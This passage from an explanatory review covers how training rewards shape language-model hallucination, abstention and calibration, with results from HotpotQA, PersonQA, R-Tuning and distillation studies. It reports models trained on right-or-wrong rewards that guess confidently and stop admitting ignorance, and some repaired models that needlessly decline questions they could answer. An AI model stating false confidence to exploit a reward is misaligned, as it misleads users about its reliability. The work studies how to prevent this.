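In support of premise 4, the habit carried over from CRAG to three other question sets, and the three-way reward didn't damage Llama's mathematics. Llama still solved 84.6% of the school problems and declined only 2.7%. The supervised model trained on some "I don't know" answers declined 91.3% of the same problems, most of which the original model could solve. But all of the factual tests use short questions, so they provide little evidence about how a model would handle a biography with dozens of claims.

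### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model that is unsure can be honest by abstaining, or by answering and reporting how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested the MIT method that subtracts a Brier score from the usual point for a right answer. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. In two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the passages the model needed. They then tested the trained models on six other sets of questions, including trivia, science and mathematics.

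The table shows accuracy and calibration error, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right.

| Reward | Right, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Right, other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| With Brier score | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

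The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong, and its calibration error was also 37 points. On the other tests, both figures were 46. A model that says it is almost 100% sure every time would produce this match. On HotpotQA, the right-or-wrong model's stated confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.50). The model trained with the Brier score had an AUROC of 0.69.

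The models had no option to abstain, so the better reward didn't prevent mistakes on HotpotQA, where the error rates were 37.0% and 37.9%. It changed the confidence the models stated with their wrong answers. A wrong answer marked "30% confident" isn't a hallucination as defined here, and a reader can decide to ignore it.

Damani and colleagues started from the pretrained model and used no demonstrations in this experiment, so reinforcement learning produced the second model's near-total confidence without any fine-tuning by imitation. Prompting that model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 37 points to 34, which suggests that calibration depended mostly on the reward.

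The gains shrank outside the training task, where calibration error rose from 3 points to 21. When the researchers asked the same question several times, the model sometimes gave contradictory answers and assigned high confidence to more than one. A test based on HotpotQA is also easier in one respect than a question about an obscure painter, because the model can use the passages to detect that information is missing.

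In a separate experiment on mathematics, the researchers demonstrated doubt to the model before rewarding it, as in Schulman and Goldberg's recipe. They fine-tuned the model to imitate 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, and then used the same reward. On other subjects, this reduced the calibration error from 25 points to 18, but accuracy fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuning made the model forget things.

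### When the score pays for guessing

Companies widely use right-or-wrong rewards to train reasoning models, because a program can easily check the answer to a mathematics problem. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured the effect of this training on how often a model says "I don't know". They trained four open models on about 40,000 competition problems and then gave them problems with no answer. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

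In one of their problems, somebody writes a set of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving an average of 35 and 7/17. In the original version, the numbers start at 1. Without that detail, nobody can work out which number was erased. A model trained in the standard way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Qwen 2.5 7B's chat version declined 30% of the unanswerable problems in a human-written set before the training and 8% afterward. Refusals fell in all four models, and most ended up declining almost nothing. The models were already poor at declining such problems before the training.

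The researchers restored the habit by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding "I don't know" on those. The table shows the results for the Qwen chat model.

| Test | Standard training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable math, declined | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable factual questions, declined | 9% | 99% |
| School math, right | 90% | 85% |
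| Competition math (AMC), right | 57% | 50% |

I would be cautious about reading the second row as generalization from mathematics to facts. Nobody can answer any of the questions in that test, such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the same model declined factual questions that do have answers, and a model that had learned to decline anything unlike a normal mathematics problem would also score 99%. The amount of unanswerable training data also matters. When half of the problems were unanswerable, the Llama model's average accuracy on solvable mathematics dropped from 36% to 25%.

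An unanswerable problem also differs from an unknown fact. The information is missing from the question, so no one can answer it, and a developer can label the example without knowing anything about the model. This makes the repair easy, but it also means that the repair doesn't directly teach a model the limits of its own knowledge, which premise 6 requires.

OpenAI's reasoning models show a similar pattern on factual questions. The *o3 and o4 mini system card* includes results for PersonQA, a test that uses publicly available facts about people. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, reprinted the numbers. If both published rates are shares of all questions, the remainder is roughly the share to which the model gave no definite answer.

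| Model | Right | Hallucinated | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The newer o3 was right more often than o1 but also wrong twice as often, mainly because it answered more questions. If wrong answers carry no penalty, o3 is the better model. If each wrong answer loses 1 point, o1 scores 31 per 100 questions and o3 scores 26. If each loses 3 points, o1 scores −1 and o3 scores −40. The smaller o4-mini scores lowest under every penalty, as would be expected of a model that has learned fewer facts but answers just as readily.

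Reports at the time presented these numbers as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more. Willison wasn't sure that one in-house test with few published details deserved so much coverage. The test is also weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because OpenAI used it on all three models and the table includes no model trained without it. The increase from o1 to o3 could reflect more training with a right-or-wrong reward, which would fit the results on small models, but OpenAI may have changed much else between the two.

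### What the rates of deployed models can tell us

The o3 and o4-mini figures are from April 2025 and are an outdated guide to the assistants people use in late 2026. Some later models abstain far more, as GPT-5-mini did in Kalai and colleagues' comparison with o4-mini. So within months, OpenAI found some way to reduce guessing in a model it still trained with reinforcement learning.

Models look worse on tests that penalize errors. Kalai's team tested four leading models of 2025, and all of them scored below zero when a wrong answer lost 3 points. Their developers have since released newer models, which may do better.

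Even up-to-date hallucination rates wouldn't show whether reinforcement learning cures hallucination. If a company's new model makes half as many factual errors as its last one, the company may have used reinforcement learning to reward abstention, or it may have pretrained a larger model that learned more facts, removed unfamiliar facts from its demonstrations, or added a search tool. Any of these would lower the rate, and companies seldom publish enough about their training to separate the effects.

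Abstention rates are also ambiguous. A model may decline a question about a private person because of a privacy rule, and the test would count that refusal the same as an admission of ignorance.

It would help to compare two copies of one large model, trained identically until the last stage, where one copy gets a right-or-wrong reward and the other loses points for errors. Wei and colleagues did this with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Among large deployed models, OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 come closest, since they show the same model before and after post-training, but they don't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

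## Is reinforcement learning necessary, or can imitation be repaired?

A well-chosen reward can teach a small model to guess less, but developers may not need reinforcement learning for this. Goldberg argues that they do, because nobody knows which facts in the demonstrations the model has already learned.

The strength of Goldberg's claim depends partly on his definition of reinforcement learning, which covers any method with an external scoring function. Suppose a developer asks a model 100 questions, marks its answers, and fine-tunes it to say "I don't know" to the 40 it got wrong. The model only copies text, but the marking determined which text it copies. If that counts as reinforcement learning, Goldberg is claiming only that somebody has to test the model to find out what it knows. If reinforcement learning means adjusting the model directly according to scores for its own answers,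 he is making a much stronger claim that could be wrong.

### Writing "I don't know" where the model fails

The most direct repair removes premise 2, that nobody can see which facts the model lacks. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a pretrained model every question in a training set and compared its answers with the correct ones. In their main method, they kept the correct answer in the training data but added "I am sure" if the model had got the question right and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. In a variant, they replaced the correct answers to the questions it had got wrong with phrases such as "It is not known".

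Policy averaging explains why this can work. In the painter example, the demonstrator named a different town depending on a fact the model couldn't see. After the replacement, whether the painter came from Porto, Braga or Faro, the training answer is "I don't know". The average is therefore "I don't know" too, and an ideal learner that can tell it is guessing will give that answer.

The table shows results for LLaMA 13B, trained with the variant and tested on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions. The table counts every answer that wasn't right as wrong.

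| Test questions | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same subjects as in training | Ordinary | 66.5% | 33.5% | 0% |
| Same subjects as in training | With "I don't know" | 38.3% | 5.7% | 56.0% |
| New subjects | Ordinary | 41.8% | 58.2% | 0% |
| New subjects | With "I don't know" | 23.0% | 7.2% | 69.8% |

On the familiar subjects, the repaired model gave up about one right answer for each wrong one it avoided, so the two models tie if a wrong answer loses 1 point. On new subjects, the repaired model scores about 16 points per 100 questions and the ordinary one −16. So the habit of declining carried over to subjects the training data didn't cover.

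One test question was where Blaine Willenborg was born. The ordinary model answered "New York", and the repaired one answered "It is not known". The correct answer is Miami, so the second reply is also false if taken literally. A phrase about the model's own knowledge, such as "I don't know", would have avoided this.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues also tested the pretrained models, which most experiments on unknown facts leave out. They asked about things that don't exist, such as the lifespan of an invented animal, and told the models they could refuse. LLaMA 13B declined 5% of these questions before fine-tuning, 2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 98% after the main R-Tuning method. In the smaller LLaMA 7B, ordinary fine-tuning raised the refusal rate from 2% to 21%. At least on this test, the pretrained models rarely refused, so imitation could not have made them much less cautious.

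Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, compared this kind of repair with reinforcement learning. They asked the chat version of Llama 2 7B each TriviaQA question ten times. If all ten answers were right, they used one of them as the training answer. Otherwise, they used a fixed sentence saying that the question was beyond the model's knowledge.

They trained one copy of the model on these answers. For the other methods, they trained a copy on half of the data, then used its answers to the other half to build preference pairs. These pairs ranked right answers above refusals on known questions, and refusals above wrong answers on unknown ones. The totals in the table count both right answers and correct refusals.

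| Method | Right | Correctly declined | Total, TriviaQA | Total, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| Supervised | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% | 69.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.9% | 40.6% | 76.5% | 65.2% |
| DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% | 66.5% |
| Best of ten answers | 38.4% | 40.6% | 79.0% | 68.0% |

Supervised training came within 2 percentage points of reinforcement learning on TriviaQA and beat it by almost 5 points on Natural Questions, which none of the models had trained on. This is strong evidence against the narrow version of Goldberg's claim.

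The supervised model also guessed the least. By the researchers' labels, it should have declined 55% of the TriviaQA questions. It attempted some of these, amounting to about 9% of all the questions, compared with 14% for reinforcement learning and 16% for DPO. But it was too cautious, and declined another 19% of the questions even though it knew the answers. Cheng and colleagues encouraged this by training the model to say it didn't know even when it got a question right nine times out of ten. When they relaxed this rule, the model declined less and gave more right answers. The rule therefore works much like the penalty for a wrong answer in reinforcement learning.

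A rule can also be too lenient. The supervised model in Wei and colleagues' TruthRL experiments skipped questions more or less at random, but its training data gave "I don't know" as the answer only to questions the model had failed 256 times in a row. A model with a 2% chance of guessing an answer will almost always get it right at least once in 256 tries, so that data would still have taught it to answer many questions on which it was mostly guessing.

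The labels also have to be based on the answers of the model being trained. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama on labels made from the answers of two other models, Mistral and Baichuan. With Mistral's labels, the total on TriviaQA fell from 74.8% to 69.0%, and the share of needless refusals rose from 19% to 28%. With Baichuan's, the total fell to 61.9% and the share rose to 36%. This was partly because these datasets contained more refusals overall, but the result fits Goldberg's warning that a model trained on another model's answers may learn to withhold facts it knows.

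Grading errors can have the same effect. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a correct answer can fail an exact match because it is missing from the list of accepted answers. A developer who relies on exact matching would then train the model to decline a question it had answered correctly.

### Using answers the model could have written

The second repair removes premise 1, that demonstrators state facts the model lacks. The model writes the factual training answers itself, so they should contain only what it already knows. In *FLAME*, Lin, Luyu Gao and colleagues (2024) began with the small experiment that Gekhman and colleagues cite. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies of 500 people, both from memory and with retrieved documents. They then trained copies of the model on these biographies, without showing them the documents, and tested them on 183 other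 people.

| Model | Right facts per biography | Wrong facts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, from memory | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1% |
| Pretrained, with documents | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55.4% |
| Fine-tuned on biographies from memory | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9% |
| Fine-tuned on biographies with documents | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7% |
| DPO, more accurate biographies from memory preferred | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6% |
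| DPO, biographies with documents preferred | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5% |

The documents helped the model a lot when it could read them. Copying biographies based on documents it couldn't see made it only 2.2 percentage points less accurate than copying its own biographies. That difference would be weak evidence by itself.

The model in the last row was trained with DPO, which learns from comparisons between answers. In every comparison, the preferred biography was based on documents, and the model had written the other from memory. This model made far more errors than the one that only imitated the document-based biographies. Learning from preferences therefore doesn't protect a model if the preferred answers come from a better-informed writer. It helped when the model wrote both answers in each pair from memory and an automatic fact-checker chose between them.

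Lin and colleagues then applied the idea to general training of Llama 2 70B. They started with 3,200 instructions with human answers, kept the answers to requests such as stories, and replaced the answers to factual requests with the pretrained model's own. The share of correct facts in the new model's biographies rose from 44.7% to 49.5%. Wrong facts fell from 26.8 to 19.5 per biography, while correct facts fell only from 21.1 to 19.9. An automatic judge rated the new model about as good at following instructions as the one trained on human answers.

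However, the pretrained model scored 53.1% when shown five example biographies, so even the repaired training made it less accurate. The pretrained model also wrote shorter biographies, which probably explains some of the difference. Preference training afterward made the repaired model's answers longer again and raised its errors to 28.5 per biography, even though some of the preference pairs rewarded factual accuracy.

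Meta combined the first two repairs in Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the principle as teaching the model to "know what it knows" without adding knowledge. Meta took a passage from the pretraining data, had Llama write a factual question about it, and sampled several answers. Llama then marked these answers against the passage. If they were consistently informative but wrong, Llama wrote a refusal, which became the training answer. Meta doesn't report how much this reduced hallucination, but the method let it test what Llama knows without people marking every answer.

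Later tests of the second repair have had mixed results. Becker and colleagues saw no benefit from training a small Qwen model on its own answers. They also tried checking those answers against Wikipedia and removing unsupported claims, which raised the share of supported claims in the model's biographies from 34% to 42%. But this model made 28% fewer supported claims than one trained on the original human answers.

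Their method of removing unknown claims from human answers worked better, and a controlled version of it helps explain why. They prepared three training sets with the same 302 refusals, varying only the factual claims in the other answers. After training on known claims alone, the model declined to write 214 of 500 biographies. With an equal mix of known and unknown claims it declined 13, and with unknown claims alone it declined 4. So demonstrating refusals may do little good if the rest of the training data still trains the model to answer beyond its knowledge.

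Becker and colleagues also compared this repair with the full training of OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage.

| OLMo 3 7B | Supported claims, biographies | Biographies declined | Supported claims, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' supervised fine-tuning | 30.7% | 9 | 77.9% |
| After preference training | 45.7% | 200 | 76.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 51.8% | 229 | 78.5% |
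| Becker's ordinary fine-tuning | 37.3% | 3 | 77.9% |
| Becker's fine-tuning without unknown claims | 47.3% | 120 | 82.7% |

WildHalu covers 500 people, places and other topics, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The repaired imitation did better than the developers' full training on WildHalu, but worse on biographies. The two methods used different data, so the comparison is rough, and nobody has tested whether combining them would be better. As a side effect of the repair, a Qwen model trained with it declined 30 of 541 general instructions, mostly requests for creative writing, where no fact was at stake.

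### Giving the model what the demonstrator knows

Leo Gao's remedy also removes premise 1, but it does so by putting the facts the model never learned in the prompt, so the demonstrator can keep writing them. Gao doubted that this could work for everything a person knows, but WebGPT does it for the pages the demonstrator consulted.

On Talk RL, Schulman said that his team began with TriviaQA, where adding web search to improve accuracy "worked pretty easily". He expected retrieval to be a big part of making models truthful. In the biographies from Lin and colleagues, retrieved documents raised the share of correct facts from 39% to 55%, which still left almost half of them wrong.

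Citations can also help with premise 6. Schulman said the people rating WebGPT's answers often knew nothing about the topic and would have found the answers very hard to judge without sources to check. Retrieval can therefore improve both the demonstrations and the scoring used in reinforcement learning.

But retrieval doesn't close every gap between the demonstrator's knowledge and the model's. A demonstrator who already knows that a painter came from Faro may search for "painters from Faro", and a model that copies this search has to guess the town before it reads anything. The search may also fail to find the answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) therefore combines retrieval with R-Tuning, testing which questions the model can answer with the retrieved documents and training it to refuse the rest.

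### How close the repairs come to reinforcement learning

The first two repairs start in the same way as reinforcement learning, by having the model answer questions. The connection is closest for the questions that Cheng and colleagues' model knew, where it learned to copy its own right answers. Suppose that reinforcement learning gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its average training step is then

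$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = P(\text{right}) \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \mid y \text{ right}\big]$$

Wrong answers contribute nothing, so the first step of reinforcement learning goes in the same direction as supervised training on the model's right answers to that question. After that, reinforcement learning draws new answers from the changed model, while supervised training keeps copying the old ones.

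Supervised training has one advantage, since the developer can write in the abstentions that reinforcement learning would have to wait for.

The disadvantage is that the labels become outdated as the model changes. Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 answers when a developer tests it. If later training makes it forget 7 of those and learn 3 new ones, ten of the 100 labels are wrong. Seven now teach the model to guess, and three teach it to withhold an answer it knows. This should happen more slowly if the training data contains few facts the model doesn't know, because learning new facts is one cause of forgetting old ones. The developer can also retest the model and update the labels. Doing this every few training steps would be very close to reinforcement learning.

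One version of R-Tuning is a harder case for Goldberg, even under his broad definition. Zhang, Diao and colleagues asked the model each question ten times and measured how much its answers varied, without checking whether any were right. They added "I am unsure" to the half of the training questions with the most varied answers. They scored how well the model's confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones, with 100 as a perfect score. On new ParaRel subjects, LLaMA 13B scored 80.9 with this method and 77.3 with the version that used correct answers to choose the labels. On new subjects from the multiple-choice test MMLU, it scored 72.7 with this method and 77.4 with the other version.

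So the labels need some evidence of what this particular model knows, but they don't always need an external judge of truth. That evidence has so far come from the model's own attempts. Goldberg is right that blind imitation can't supply it, but a developer can collect it first and then train by imitation.

### When a better-informed model scores every word

On-policy distillation combines features of reinforcement learning and imitation. A student model writes its own answer, and a teacher model gives its probabilities for each word. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The student therefore gets a signal at every word and learns how the teacher would continue after the student's mistakes.

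The teacher may still know facts that the student doesn't. Most versions of this training minimize KL(q‖π), which reverses the order of the student's and teacher's probabilities compared with ordinary imitation. For a one-word answer, the ideal student is then

$$q(y \mid x) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_z P(z \mid x)\,\log \pi(y \mid x, z)\Big)$$

This still averages the teacher's behavior over what the student can't see, but it averages log probabilities. If the teacher never says "I don't know", the student never does either, just as in ordinary policy averaging.

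Real models give every answer at least a tiny probability, so the reversed measure can push an unsure student slightly toward abstaining. Suppose the teacher knows each painter's birth town and gives the right town 98.8%, each of the two wrong towns 0.1% and "I don't know" 1%. When unsure, the ideal student would abstain 1% of the time with ordinary imitation and 19% with the reversed measure, because the teacher always gives "I don't know" a higher probability than a wrong town. If the teacher gave "I don't know" only 0.1%, the 19% would drop to about 2%. The strength of the push therefore depends on how likely the teacher is to say "I don't know" compared with a wrong town, though it has no reason to say either.

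The self-distillation experiments by Zhang, Peng and colleagues use this kind of training with a teacher that sees extra information. The student's average stated confidence rose in all eight comparisons, which covered two models, two tasks and two training methods. Accuracy rose more than confidence did, so overconfidence fell in all eight, though sometimes only slightly. When Qwen3-8B learned to use software tools, for example, its stated confidence rose from 97.1% to 99.6%, and its overconfidence fell from 32.4 percentage points to 32.0.

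The variant that used the student's own success rate, which again required marking its attempts, left Qwen3-8B underconfident by 1 to 12 points. The other model, Olmo-3-7B, was still overconfident by 8 to 23 points.

A teacher can pass on good judgment about when to abstain if it knows no more than the student. In *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), the teacher is a frozen copy of the student with an added prompt about when to abstain. The student learns to behave as if it had that prompt, and the researchers report that a single training example was enough to change when it abstains. The method needs neither correct answers nor labels for which questions are answerable. But the student learns from the prompted model's judgment, which may be poor. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, Llama 2 with only a prompt answered wrongly or declined needlessly on a third of the questions.

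*Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) tests a method that uses both a weak and a strong teacher. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, a Qwen3 student correctly abstained 71.6% of the time, 1.7 percentage points more than with the best competing method. It also did better than its strong teacher. But each question comes with a passage that both student and teacher can read, so the result can't show what a student would learn from a teacher that remembers more facts.

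*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review of research on models that carry out long tasks, warns that a student model may not inherit its teacher's calibration. On-policy distillation might narrow the gap because the student trains on situations it gets into itself, but none of the reviewed work had tested this.
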